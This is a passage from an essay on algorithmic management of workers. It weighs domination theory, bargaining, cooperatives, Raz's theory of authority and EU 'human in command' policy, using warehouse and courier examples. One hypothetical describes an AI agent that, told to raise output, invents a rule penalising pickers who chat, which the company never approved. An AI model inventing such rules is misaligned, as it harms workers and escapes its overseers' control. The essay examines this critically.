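The case is good evidence that adding a human decision-maker may not change the outcome. If a rider with flu had phoned Deliveroo, an employee following the company's procedures would have had to say that flu was not one of the two exceptions. The case is weaker evidence for the republican view as a whole. Zompì was deciding a discrimination claim in a summary procedure and did not object to scoring riders as such. Deliveroo could have met her objection by adding strikes, illness and family care to its list of exceptions, but it would still have had the power to rank riders and change the ranking whenever it liked.

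### Bargaining over the software

If the wrong is that workers do not control the power over them, the obvious remedy is to give them a share of that control. In Social Europe in November 2026, the labour lawyers Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano argued for doing this through collective bargaining. Unions have traditionally negotiated over pay, hours, tasks, performance targets and discipline. When an employer buys software with decisions on these matters already built in, the decisions are no longer negotiated and start to look like technical necessities.

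In a warehouse, a union could bargain over the target of 100 items an hour and over what happens to a picker who manages only 80. It could also negotiate which data the company may collect, how long it may keep them, and whether it may use them to discipline anyone. It could bargain over the scanner's design too, for example by asking that the clock stop when a picker reports a blocked aisle. Aloisi and De Stefano would let representatives negotiate before the employer introduces a system and whenever it substantially modifies one, even if a collective agreement is already in force. Representatives would need help from independent experts. Workers without a union could take part through joint committees, and everyone would have a minimum set of legal rights. They want the EU's proposed Quality Jobs Act to promote all this.

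They do not think consultation is enough, since workers who hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it have no real influence over it. Yet the experiment they cite in favour of involving workers is about consultation. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez's working paper for the OECD, describes a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The researchers simulated an algorithmic management system and varied it in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the firms' works councils then discussed how it should operate. They agreed on a design that, in their own judgement, kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better.

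The two aims can therefore be compatible, at least in a simulation. The agreed design may not work as well on a factory floor, and Milanez calls for further studies with more participants, in other industries and countries. The study was also set in Germany, where employees elect works councils whose co-determination rights extend to AI systems and algorithms, according to the INCODING project's *Case studies report* (2023). At Deutsche Telekom, company agreements give the works council a veto. Managers used to needing the other side's consent may listen more carefully than managers who can do as they like, so consultation might achieve less elsewhere.

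There are signs that it often does. The trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63 per cent of firms in an OECD survey said they consulted workers about these systems, but that they mainly consulted managers. TUAC also cites evidence from the Nordic countries that the harms are smaller where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. TUAC has an interest in that conclusion, though the finding fits the republican argument well.

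Bargaining also requires workers to find one another and choose who speaks for them, which is difficult when they meet only through an app. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that the EU's directive on platform work requires companies to give workers a private channel for communicating and organising. Workers also gain little control from an agreement if their employer can pick the union that signs it. In September 2020 the delivery companies' association, while other negotiations were still pending, signed a national agreement with the union UGL Rider. The three CGIL unions returned to the Tribunale di Bologna with a complaint of anti-union conduct. *Tribunale di Bologna e CCNL Riders* (Fava, 2021) reports that in June 2021 the court ordered Deliveroo to stop applying the agreement to its riders.

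### A cooperative that votes for an AI manager

Workers have even more control if they own the company. Muldoon and Raekstad give the example of CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives with its own dispatch software. The program matches couriers with orders by location and calculates routes and delivery times, much as a commercial app does. But the couriers answer to no separate owners, and they can decide together what goals the program should serve.

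The 40 members of such a cooperative might vote 31 to 9 to let an AI model manage them. It would assign orders, set delivery times and cut the shifts of anyone who is persistently late, without needing anyone's approval. On the republican view, this can be free of the wrong if the members can change the targets, appeal against a cut and vote the model out. The couriers would then control the system without a human in the loop, whereas having a manager sign every dismissal in a warehouse puts a human in the loop but gives the pickers no control.

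People who still find the cooperative's arrangement degrading must be objecting to something other than domination. They may think that a courier who makes no decisions all day is badly treated, whoever chose the system. Or they may think that orders should come only from someone who can answer for them, although the 31 members who adopted the model can at least answer to the other nine for that choice.

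The nine are a problem for republicans too. They are like citizens who must obey a law they voted against, which is tolerable if they have an equal vote and some chance of winning next time. But if they are the only members who work nights, and the majority keeps voting to give night workers the worst orders, an equal vote will not protect them. They would need rights that the majority could not take away. Muldoon and Raekstad add that managers in a cooperative can come to dominate members who take little part in meetings, and that members may find it harder to complain than in an ordinary firm if everyone prizes harmony. Members could also lose control of an AI manager if they stopped understanding how it shares out the work, even if they voted every year to keep it.

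Competition is a further problem. Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist revolutionary, argued that workers' cooperatives end up either behaving like capitalist firms or closing. Suppose a rival promises delivery in 20 minutes and a cooperative's members, who would prefer 30, vote to match it. They have set their own target, but they chose 20 minutes only because they feared losing customers. Some republicans would say that the market dominates them. Others think only people and organised groups can dominate, and would have to call this a different kind of hardship.

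### An AI manager with wide discretion

The claim that software is the employer's instrument is easier to accept for a program that applies a rule someone at the company wrote than for an AI agent. An AI agent is a model that takes actions over time with tools such as email, payments and messaging. Suppose a company tells an agent to raise output in a warehouse. The agent finds that pickers who chat are slower and starts giving them worse shifts. No manager thought of this rule, and the company might have forbidden it.

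The company is still responsible on Muldoon and Raekstad's account, because it installed the agent and keeps it running. A company that gives a foreman discretion cannot excuse a cruel rule he invents by saying that it never asked for one. Domination also depends on what a party can do, whatever it intends, so it is enough that the company can overrule the agent and the pickers cannot. This gives the republican view an advantage over the argument that machines cannot answer for their orders, which has trouble with demands that no one at the company adopted.

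But a company that cannot follow the thousands of decisions its agent makes each day controls the agent only in the sense that it could switch it off. If the company has also dismissed the managers who knew how to run the warehouse, it may be afraid to do even that. Muldoon and Raekstad mention an imaginary legislator who sets up a regime of automata to rule people and dies soon afterwards. They count this as algorithmic domination, so their definition doesn't require a living master, though they think the masters in today's workplaces are easy to identify. A company's pickers come closer to the position of the legislator's subjects as the company becomes less able to stop or correct its agent.

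That would weaken the remedy as well. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to remain responsible for software they buy, and vendors to be accountable for its flaws. A vendor that updates a model overnight could change how it treats pickers without the agreement of the employer or the union. A negotiated target of 100 items an hour would then not protect the pickers from a new rule about chatting. The union would have to bargain over the agent's goals, what it must never do and who can stop it. The employer could keep such an agreement only if the employer could make the agent comply.

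## The view that direction by AI can be legitimate

A union that bargains over what an AI agent may tell its members to do has accepted that the agent may give them some instructions. According to one well-known theory, an authority earns obedience by helping people do what they already had reason to do. Software can sometimes do that better than a supervisor, so on this theory its direction could be legitimate.

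### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception of authority, has two main tests.

Raz calls one of these tests the normal justification thesis. The normal way to show that directives have authority over a person is to show that he is "likely better to comply with reasons that apply to him" if he accepts the directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow directly the reasons he has apart from them (quoted in Quigley 2023, *Against Deference to Authority*). The other test is the independence condition. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) states it as a requirement that, on the matter in question, conforming to those reasons is better than deciding for oneself without authority. For example, a wise aunt might pick a better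 husband for her niece than the niece would, but the niece has good reason to choose her own.

Raz adds that directives must come from the authority's attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it directs. When they do, a directive replaces those people's own weighing of the reasons. Adams gives an example in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*. If a coworker asks you to come to a meeting, you have a reason to go that may be outweighed by being busy, but if your boss orders you to go, being busy no longer counts as a reason to stay away.

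Suppose a parcel driver's company plans routes with software that uses live traffic data. Over 100 trips, the driver and the software disagree about the fastest route 40 times, and the software is right in 34 of those cases. If the driver always follows the software, 6 trips take longer than necessary. If the driver overrules it 20 times, 14 trips take longer than necessary, even if those 20 include all 6 of the software's mistakes. The driver does better to treat the software's route as settled, so the software passes the first test. It also passes the independence condition, since hardly anyone needs to choose a delivery route for themselves.

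Raz also replies to the complaint that following a machine degrades a reasoning person. In a passage that Kirby quotes, he compares following an authority with taking advice or being guided by "technical devices". In all three, people use their own judgement to decide what to rely on. The driver who follows the software after watching it outperform her for a month has reasoned well.

The argument doesn't extend far beyond routes, though. Raz judges authority person by person and subject by subject. For example, he says a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should defer to it on other matters. By the same reasoning, a driver who knows the town well enough to choose better routes than the software need not follow its routes, and no driver need let it decide when to have lunch.

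It also matters whose reasons the software serves. Suppose the company sets the software to avoid tolls, which saves £3 a trip and adds 20 minutes. A driver on an hourly wage took a job delivering parcels as the company wants, so the company's costs are among her reasons. But a self-employed courier paid a fixed sum per parcel works the extra 20 minutes unpaid. Adams holds that someone who commands others for their own benefit, without considering the people they command, has no authority over them.

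The argument does not extend to dismissing a driver or cutting her shifts. It depends on whether she does better by following an instruction, such as a route, and a dismissal gives her no instruction to follow. It takes away her job, usually for the company's reasons. If a recommendation to dismiss directs anyone, it directs the manager, so a defender of the software would have to show that the manager would do better to treat the recommendation as binding. Predicting performance more accurately than the manager could would not be enough, because the manager also has reasons to do things unrelated to accuracy, such as hearing the driver's side.

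Philosophers who have applied Raz's theory to AI have mostly written about uses other than directing people at work. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which is about law-making, counts AI among the entities that might claim authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a superintelligent AI with a role in government. It points out that Raz's theory applies only where people can still judge for themselves how well the authority performs, which may be impossible if the AI is far more capable than they are.

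Raz wrote that the legitimacy of an authority must be "knowable to its subjects". Kirby thinks other parts of Raz's work suggest the opposite, and Placani criticises the requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Even if the requirement holds, routing software can largely meet it, because a driver can check arrival times without understanding the program. The philosopher Seth Lazar asks for more than a good record. In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he calls the most powerful AI systems deeply inscrutable and doubts that they could meet even a publicity requirement, a basic standard of legitimate government. His standard seems too strict for choosing a driver's route, but it is about right for a "reliability" score, because a worker has nothing like an arrival time to check the score against.

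### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (2007), a reply to Raz, Kenneth Himma grants that a doctor knows more about a patient's health than the patient does. But the patient can usually benefit from that knowledge by giving the doctor's advice great weight while keeping the final decision. People who can get the benefits of obedience without giving up their own judgement should keep it. Himma notes that people with cancer or AIDS often check their doctors' advice against the latest research, and he thinks this is sensible.

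The parcel driver could do the same. If she overrules the software only 8 times and is right in 6 of them, she makes 2 slow trips instead of the 6 she would have made by always obeying it. Overruling reduces her slow trips as long as she is right more than half the time she does it. Himma accepts that some people can't manage this. When the expert knows much more than they do, second-guessing does more harm than good, and he agrees that it can then be rational to treat the expert's word as binding. He considers how often that happens an empirical question.

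Quigley points out that people who are not experts can be right to disobey because they happen to know one relevant fact. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. The driver may know little about traffic but can see a tree lying across the road. Raz's exception for experts does not cover her. And if she has to ask at every junction whether this is one of the exceptions, she is no longer treating the software's route as settled. Quigley suggests replacing strict deference with a habit of obedience, which people follow without much thought until something prompts them to reconsider. This suits software well, and employers can support it by letting drivers report the tree and turn round without losing points.

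Himma's other argument is more awkward for employers, because it implies that being right does not in itself give anyone the right to punish. If an adviser were never wrong about what morality requires, you ought to do what she says, but only because it is right, and she would have no right to punish you for ignoring her. Similarly, if someone else's child steals from you, the child has wronged you, but you normally have no right to punish the child. The parents do, because the child owes them obedience. So even if the routing software were always right, a driver who ignored it would be foolish, and perhaps letting customers down, but that alone would not give anyone the right to cut her shifts.

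Other philosophers agree that expertise is not enough to give someone authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* reports that the political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Darwall, whose theory lies behind the argument that machines cannot answer for their orders, says in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. Adams borrows much from Raz but looks at both sides of the relationship. On this relational account, whoever gives a command demands deference from another person, and needs the standing to demand it. Strangers who tell a smoker in the street to stop are right that the smoker should, but still get the answer "Just who do you think you are?" Adams sets four conditions for having this standing, which are duty, precedence, acceptance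 and trustworthiness. They govern relations between persons, so software could not meet them on its own behalf.

A defender of AI direction can reply that much of what software does at work is coordination. Suppose a program sends 30 pickers one way round a warehouse with narrow aisles. A picker who goes the other way may save herself a minute but delay six colleagues by two minutes each. She can't simply give the program's route great weight and then decide for herself, because the best route depends on where the others are going, which the program decides. Himma discusses a similar case, the rule about which side of the road to drive on. He agrees that the rule changes what drivers ought to do, but says that someone who breaks it does wrong by endangering other people, not by disobeying the authority.

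A defender of direction by AI can accept that pickers cannot owe anything to a program, because they may still owe it to one another to follow it. But a program could coordinate pickers perfectly at a pace that injures them, and Quigley notes that tyrants can coordinate people too. Coordination also gives the company no more right to punish pickers than expertise does.

### Authority on loan from the employer

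The most obvious source of an employer's right to direct workers is the employment contract. Employees normally agree to follow their employer's reasonable instructions, which the employer can give in person, through a supervisor or on a noticeboard. On this argument, a warehouse picker's scanner is another way to deliver those instructions. The software needs no authority of its own, so its judgement doesn't have to be better than the picker's, and it doesn't have to be accountable. The company has the authority and can answer for using it.

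But people who need wages often accept terms they had no part in writing. BusinessEurope, the confederation that represents European employers, acknowledges in its policy note *Algorithmic management at work* (December 2023) the EU data-protection board's view that workers can rarely give free consent to an employer's use of their data. It also reports that some experts doubt whether people who know little about AI can give informed consent to it. Lazar, writing about digital platforms in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), argues that people would lose so much by leaving the digital world entirely that leaving is not a reasonable alternative, although he still gives consent some role. A courier in a town where every restaurant uses the same app is in a similar position.

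According to Kirby, Raz thought consent could make an authority legitimate if it almost passes the other tests, but not if it clearly fails them. A follower of Raz who cites the contract to justify a penalty therefore still has to ask whether the arrangement serves the worker.

The best reply is that supervisors get their authority from the same contract. If economic pressure invalidates a picker's consent to the scanner, it also invalidates her consent to the supervisor, and gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. This seems right, but it shows only that the software is no worse than a supervisor. Someone who thinks the real wrong is domination would agree, and conclude that the company should have less power over her in both cases.

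A company can let software fill in the details of its instructions, as it lets a supervisor do, provided it has set limits and would defend any instruction within them. It might allow a program to choose the order of picking and set a pace of up to 100 items an hour, but not to change the rota. The program's instructions on order and pace would then be the company's, but a cut in shifts would not be unless the company had authorised the program to make such cuts too. What the worker agreed to also matters, and a picker who signed her contract ten years before the company bought the program might reasonably say that she had not agreed to this arrangement.

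### Compared with real managers

BusinessEurope points out that people's decisions at work can be "opaque and biased as well", whereas critics of algorithmic management tend to compare it with a decent human manager. BusinessEurope argues that more objective evaluation could bring recognition and promotion to workers whom managers have often overlooked, such as disabled people, ethnic minorities and people who speak the local language as a second language.

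Suppose a company plans to take a shift away from any picker who averages below 90 items an hour. It first applies the rule to last year's records for 200 pickers, half of them aged over 50, and finds that it would have taken a shift from 8 of the younger pickers and 24 of the older ones. The company can then try a threshold of 80, find that the figures fall to 4 and 6, and ask whether it needs the higher one. It cannot test in the same way how a less prejudiced supervisor would have assigned last year's shifts. Supervisors may not know why they gave the good shifts to the people they did, and if they know, they may not say.

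The evidence that software makes workplaces fairer is weaker than the argument. BusinessEurope cites an OECD survey in which 45 per cent of workers who used AI in finance, and 43 per cent in manufacturing, thought it had improved how fairly their manager treated them. These are opinions from everyone who used AI at work, not just those managed with its help. BusinessEurope acknowledges that respondents managed with the help of software were less positive about AI's effects on their work than those who used it in other ways. It adds that the survey may have missed people who had no complaints because they didn't know that software was involved. Workers do sometimes prefer software to a person. In a field experiment in warehouses, they thought an algorithm assigned tasks more fairly than a person did.

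Consistency can also do harm. A company that uses one biased program in 50 warehouses can harm thousands of people, far more than a prejudiced supervisor with a team of 20 can. BusinessEurope accepts that a system that copies existing biases will lead to systematic discrimination. Treating everyone alike can also be unfair, as the court in Bologna found with Deliveroo's scores.

A defender of direction by AI can answer that a mistake that affects everyone in the same way is easier to find, and that correcting it once corrects it everywhere, whereas 50 supervisors would each need retraining. This advantage depends on somebody being able to examine the system, and Deliveroo's riders could not check how the company calculated their scores.

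BusinessEurope thinks companies can be transparent without disclosing everything, and that it can be enough to tell workers the main factors behind a decision or what would have changed it. A picker who learns that she would have kept her shift at 90 items an hour knows what to aim for. But she still can't tell whether 90 is a reasonable number, or whether older pickers lose more shifts under it than younger ones, because that takes the records for all 200 pickers.

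By this comparison, software is better when a rule is worth having but managers apply it unevenly, while people are better at handling cases the rule doesn't fit, as on the Amazon courier's first shift. An employer could have software apply the rule and a supervisor decide the exceptions, though the supervisor could then show favouritism in those decisions.

### The employers' case against new rules

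Employers' organisations argue that companies should be free to decide how to use these systems. In a 2023 note, BusinessEurope said that the risks depend on how companies use the systems, that companies outside platform work had barely begun to adopt algorithmic management, and that evidence about its effects there was scarce. It wanted employers and unions to discuss a code of ethical principles, which they could revise as the technology changed. It said existing laws on data protection, discrimination, health and safety, and consultation already dealt with most of the risks, so it saw no need for new EU legislation.

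The question became more pressing when the European Commission began work on a Quality Jobs Act, which may include rules on algorithmic management for ordinary employers. In its January reply to the first consultation, BusinessEurope (2026) called further legal requirements unnecessary and warned that they would delay the use of AI and widen Europe's productivity gap with other regions. It described the EU's directive on platform work as over-prescriptive and said that a law designed for one type of company could not be the benchmark for the rest. Instead it asked for a guide to the existing requirements, investment in skills and lower compliance costs for small firms. The German employers' confederation BDA similarly argued in its *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026) that collective agreements should take precedence over additional EU law. The Commission kept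 algorithmic management among its five priorities when it opened a second round of consultation in July (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Unions were still waiting for the proposal on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, according to a press release from the building workers' federation EFBWW.

In 2023 BusinessEurope opposed legislation partly because few traditional workplaces used algorithmic management, but by 2026 one of its reasons was that the practice was "already firmly embedded in corporate workflows", which new rules would disrupt. Some of the difference comes from the definition, since the 2023 note counted only AI and the 2026 one included simpler software. Even so, it is unclear what level of use BusinessEurope would have accepted as a reason for a law.

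The main objection is that existing laws leave gaps. Aloisi and De Stefano argue in Social Europe that an employer can comply fully with data-protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules and too much pressure. The platform directive covers only platform work, and the AI Act covers only some of the tools. Health and safety law gives BusinessEurope a partial answer, because it requires employers to assess the risks of the tools they introduce, including risks to mental health. That should cover a picking rate that makes people ill, but it doesn't clearly cover one that is merely unfair, or a rota that changes every three days for no good reason.

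Employers, rather like the labour lawyers, would leave such matters to negotiation. The two groups disagree about the legal minimum that Aloisi and De Stefano want for all workers, including those with nobody to negotiate for them. BusinessEurope opposes further legal requirements and, in the same reply, strongly opposes any mandatory threshold for how many workers collective agreements must cover. A picker in a warehouse without a union would have to rely on existing law and whatever code the company chose to adopt.

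Still, BusinessEurope does not argue that software should manage people by itself. In 2020 it signed an agreement with European unions that commits both sides to keeping humans in control of AI at work, though it says this principle must not stop companies from using the technology. In a 2023 note, it interprets EU data-protection law as effectively prohibiting fully automatic management decisions about employees. It calls this "broadly justified" because, in its view, software is worse than human managers at taking account of soft skills and relationships.

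## What ethics guidelines reserve for human decision

Governments and international bodies have promised to keep people in control of AI at work, as European employers and unions did in 2020. Most of these promises are in guidelines that no court enforces, and they can mean several things for a warehouse picker. The strictest interpretation would forbid software to direct people at all. A milder one would let software direct them but reserve some final decisions, such as dismissal, for a person. The mildest would let software decide anything, as long as someone supervises it and workers can appeal.

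### Where "human-in-command" came from

The phrase entered AI policy through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body of representatives of employers, workers and other groups that advises the EU's institutions. In 2017 it adopted an opinion on AI drafted by Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of its Workers' Group. The EESC's press release *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Muller's definition of the approach: "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times." For Muller, this meant that people should have technical control of AI and also decide "if, when and how" to use it and which tasks to hand over to it.

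Under this definition, people can be in command and still take orders from software. Muller said it was up to "us" whether AI should do certain jobs or make medical decisions, so presumably "we" could let it run a warehouse. But in a warehouse the directors choose the software, and the pickers may not hear of it until the scanners arrive. Muller's definition doesn't specify whether the pickers are among the people in command.

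In more specific remarks, reported in Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller said that a person should make the decision if the risk is high, perhaps with a machine's help. Otherwise the machine can decide, as long as a person can explain the reasons for its decision. Muller used the phrase "in command" for the human's role in this second case. By this rule, software could send a warehouse picker to a shelf if somebody at the company could explain why it chose that shelf. A dismissal would presumably count as high risk, but it is unclear whether a cut in next week's shifts would.

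UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions that represents more than 20 million workers, took up the phrase the same year and listed an EESC opinion among its sources. The federation's *Top 10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes it an "absolute precondition" that machines keep the legal status of tools and that "legal persons" keep control of and responsibility for them. Because a company is a legal person, it could let its software run the shop floor unattended and still respect this principle, if it accepted responsibility for the results.

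UNI asked employers to consult workers about AI systems, to explain their use in recruitment, promotion and dismissal, and to let workers appeal to a human being against a decision that AI had made. It did not ask for a ban on direction by software, or even for a person to make every dismissal, although it had no employer to persuade when it wrote its demands. UNI meant its members to write these demands for oversight and appeal into collective agreements, which may be why it chose ones that an employer might accept.

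*Work for a brighter future*, the 2019 report of the Global Commission on the Future of Work, called for a human-in-command approach that "ensures that the final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings". The International Labour Organization (ILO) had set up the commission with members from governments, unions, business and universities. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, who co-chaired it, said that labour must not be "a robot" and that technology should not reduce workers' control, VOA reported.

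Read literally, the ILO commission's rule would require a person to make even the choice of which shelf a picker goes to, because that choice affects the picker's work and is final if nobody checks it. Hardly any large warehouse could comply. The commission more likely had hiring, firing and similar decisions in mind, and leaving "final" undefined allowed members who disagreed about other decisions to sign the same rule. The commission also wanted workers and managers to negotiate the design of work, which would give pickers more influence over the scanner than a right to have a manager sign off on decisions.

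### A line in the sand

In September 2018, the EESC came closest to forbidding machines from directing people at work. Its opinion on AI and jobs, drafted by Franca Salis-Madinier, asked the European Commission to set a clear limit in its forthcoming ethics guidelines, so that a human being is never the machine's "executor" (*esecutore* in the Italian version, the EESC's *L'intelligenza artificiale* (2018)). An English summary, the EESC's *Artificial intelligence*, calls this limit "a line in the sand". The opinion also recommended ethics training for engineers, to prevent a "digital Taylorism" in which people only carry out instructions from machines. Members passed it by 183 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions, so almost every employers' representative who voted must have supported it.

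It is less clear what they supported. Elsewhere the opinion recommends defining which tasks and responsibilities stay with workers, and letting them keep some ownership of their work, so that they do not become "mere" executors. That sounds like an objection to jobs that consist only of following instructions. A picker whose scanner chooses every shelf and sets the pace has little left to decide, whereas a home-care nurse whose software sets the order of visits still decides what to do for each patient. The reasoning resembles the argument from dignity, and the opinion supports it with a line from the ILO's constitution about the satisfaction of using all one's skills and knowledge at work.

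In April 2019, the European Commission's expert group of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines did not include the line that the EESC had asked for. They made "human agency and oversight" the first of seven requirements and treated human-in-command, in much the same sense as Muller's, as one way of meeting it. The group also wrote that AI should support people at work and aim to create meaningful jobs. The guidelines therefore require human oversight but do not reserve any particular management decision for humans.

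The group compromised to reach agreement. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to it, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the final text had watered down the "red lines" he had helped to draft on uses such as autonomous weapons and the social scoring of citizens. If the group could not keep the word "non-negotiable" for those uses, it was unlikely to forbid AI from directing workers through a scanner.

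Salis-Madinier also drafted the EESC's response, *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), which members passed by 198 votes to 1. It welcomed human oversight but did not repeat the demand about executors. Instead, it said that people must "retain the freedom to decide differently from the AI system". That sentence concerns citizens who use AI systems. If it applied to a picker, it would mean the picker could go to another shelf without losing points. The paragraph about workers asks employers to inform and consult them. The only power over a machine that the opinion gives workers during a shift is an "emergency brake", which means employers should train them to stop AI systems and robots in an emergency.

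### What employers and unions have signed

Under the 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation between Europe's employers' bodies and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), an employer that uses AI in recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal must tell workers how. A worker affected by a decision can contest the outcome or ask for a person to intervene. Although the agreement names dismissal specifically, it does not reserve the decision for a person.

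Guidance for Wales's devolved public bodies went further in November 2024. The Workforce Partnership Council, which brings together public employers, unions and the Welsh Government, prepared it with help from the labour lawyer Philippa Collins. The guidance requires a "human in command" of strategic decisions about a system and a "human in the loop" in its daily running. A senior manager must answer for each system and be able to overrule it. The guidance reserves some decisions for humans by requiring "active human involvement" in those that significantly affect an individual.

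It also suggests uses that employers and unions may want to rule out altogether, including emotion recognition and the automation of "any part" of disciplinary or capability processes (capability processes are British procedures for dealing with staff who perform poorly). Read literally, "any part" would cover a program that starts a procedure by flagging a slow picker, long before anyone considers dismissal. The list is only a suggestion, and each employer and its unions must agree on their own list.

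The Welsh partners list "issuing instructions and sequencing tasks" among the functions employers can automate, but they do not reserve these for people. The closest they come is to include, among the uses to rule out, systems that put undue pressure on people to risk their health or wellbeing. A union could use that to oppose a rate of 100 items an hour if it was injuring pickers, but not if the rate was comfortable, however little the pickers had to decide.

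Under the glossary's definition, a human is in the loop if they can "intervene in some significant way", for example by training, tuning or testing the program. An engineer who adjusts the rota software every few months would qualify without ever seeing a rota. The main text sets a stricter standard, but an employer who wanted to do the minimum could rely on the glossary instead.

Some companies have made narrower promises to their own staff. The Welsh Government guidance praises a 2020 agreement at IBM in Germany that makes people responsible for decisions. Other company agreements forbid employers to use the data their systems collect for discipline or dismissal. This restriction doesn't determine who gives the orders, but it may change them more than a manager's signature would, because an instruction becomes more like advice if the company cannot use the scanner's record against a picker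 who ignores it.

### Appeal in place of approval

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that governments founded to support AI research, published ten principles for "fair work" in November 2022. Cant (2022) wrote the principles in *AI for Fair Work Report* with colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, after reviewing 311 publications, interviewing 21 people and collecting 117 survey responses. The interviewers sought out trade unionists because earlier discussions had mostly excluded them. The report is blunter than most of the other texts because it expressed its contributors' personal opinions, which meant that no government or company had to approve every sentence.

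Cant argues that putting a person in the loop does little to reduce the risk of unfair decisions. Supervisors often lack the time, skill or knowledge to catch a bad decision, and they may also have reasons to let it through. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on output has little incentive to protect a picker's rest breaks. Cant would therefore give the power to intervene to the person with the strongest interest in a fair result, much as courts rely on the losing side, rather than an observer, to appeal.

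Workers would have the right to get an explanation of a particular decision, to challenge it before a body on which workers have significant representation, to have an unfair decision undone, and to have the process changed so that it does not happen again. These rights would apply to any decision that AI "informed" as well as those it made, so a company could not avoid them by having a manager sign the software's recommendation, as it might under UNI's wording. Senior managers would be accountable for what the system decides.

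Cant also wants red lines and thinks some forms of invasive surveillance could never be fair, but direction by software is not one of the red lines. The report's proposals assume that AI will make decisions at work and are meant to make those decisions easier to overturn.

### One phrase on both sides of the vote

By 2025, employers were also using the slogan "human in command", which a member of the EESC's Workers' Group had launched. The EESC's *Pro-worker AI* opinion insisted that humans remain in control "in all human-machine interactions" and called for an EU law that would extend the rules on platform work to all workers. The Employers' Group proposed a counter-opinion, which lost by 136 votes to 112. According to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*, the group's president, Stefano Mallia, argued that the EU already had a comprehensive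 legal framework and should enforce it, "ensuring that the 'human in command' principle is followed".

The argument came up again in March 2026, when the EESC issued an opinion on AI and job quality at the request of Cyprus, which then held the EU presidency. The Spanish version, the EESC's *Mejorar la calidad del empleo y las condiciones de trabajo* (2026), calls for effective human control of automated decisions. Here again, the proposed rights are to oversight and appeal, with workers entitled to human oversight and to ask for human review of decisions that significantly affect their jobs. The opinion treats heavier workloads and loss of autonomy as health risks that employers must assess, which has some bearing on the pace of work. It also supports extending the principles of the platform directive to other workers.

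Some members tried to replace that last sentence with one stressing the importance of "human control", but lost by 128 votes to 99. A similar amendment elsewhere in the text failed by 131 to 96. The members who wanted the change evidently found the principle easier to accept than the rules. A principle without rules lets an employer decide for itself what human control requires.

The opinion as a whole passed by 157 to 77, with 10 abstentions. The 2018 opinion had passed by a much wider margin, 183 to 1, although the two opinions differ in many ways. Employers' representatives had been willing to declare that no one should be a machine's executor when this was a recommendation for someone else's ethics guidelines, but agreement was harder to find once the Commission was considering a law.

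In December 2025 the European Parliament, which can ask the Commission for legislation but cannot propose it, adopted a report by the Polish member Andrzej Buła. Members wanted people to have the decisive say on renewing and ending contracts and on changes to pay, according to Poland Insight's *MEPs Call for EU Rules on Algorithmic Management* (2026). They also wanted human oversight of all workplace decisions, as ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems* reported. Whether a person must decide on a cut to a picker's shifts depends on what counts as a change to pay, because the cut lowers the picker's earnings but not the hourly rate.

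The Commission welcomed the resolution in March but did not commit to a law, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work, European Commission keeps its intentions vague* (2026). By then, the unions no longer thought voluntary commitments were enough. ETUC (2026), which had signed the 2020 agreement, called for binding EU legislation on algorithmic management in its reply to the Commission's consultation.

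The US Department of Labor drew much the same line as the Parliament in October 2024, when it advised employers not to rely solely on AI for significant employment decisions. That advice would cover a dismissal but probably not the choice of which shelf a worker goes to next.

### The warehouse under four of the texts

Four of these texts would apply to the picker's shift as follows. Applying them takes some interpretation, since none was written with a scanner's instructions in mind.

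| Step | EESC, 2018 | UNI Global Union, 2017 | Cant, 2022 | Welsh Government, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sends the picker to a shelf | Objects if the job consists only of following such instructions | Allows it; the picker can appeal to a person | Allows it; the picker can ask for reasons and appeal | Allows it; a senior manager answers for the system |
| 2. Sets 100 items an hour | Objects on the same ground; wants understandable criteria | Allows it after consulting workers | Allows it; workers can appeal and bargain over it | Allows it; employer and union may rule it out if it endangers health |
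| 3. Flags a fall to 80 | Allows it if the criteria are clear | Allows it; workers should have access to the data | Allows it; the picker can ask for reasons and appeal | Allows it; employer and union may rule it out if it starts a formal procedure |
| 4. Cuts next week's shifts | Allows it if a person can intervene | Allows it; a person reviews it on appeal | Allows it; an appeal body can restore the shifts | Requires a person's active involvement if the effect is significant |
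| 5. Recommends dismissal | Allows it if a person can intervene | Allows it; the picker has a right to an explanation | Allows it; the picker can appeal even if a manager signed | Requires a person's active involvement; employer and union may rule out the recommendation |

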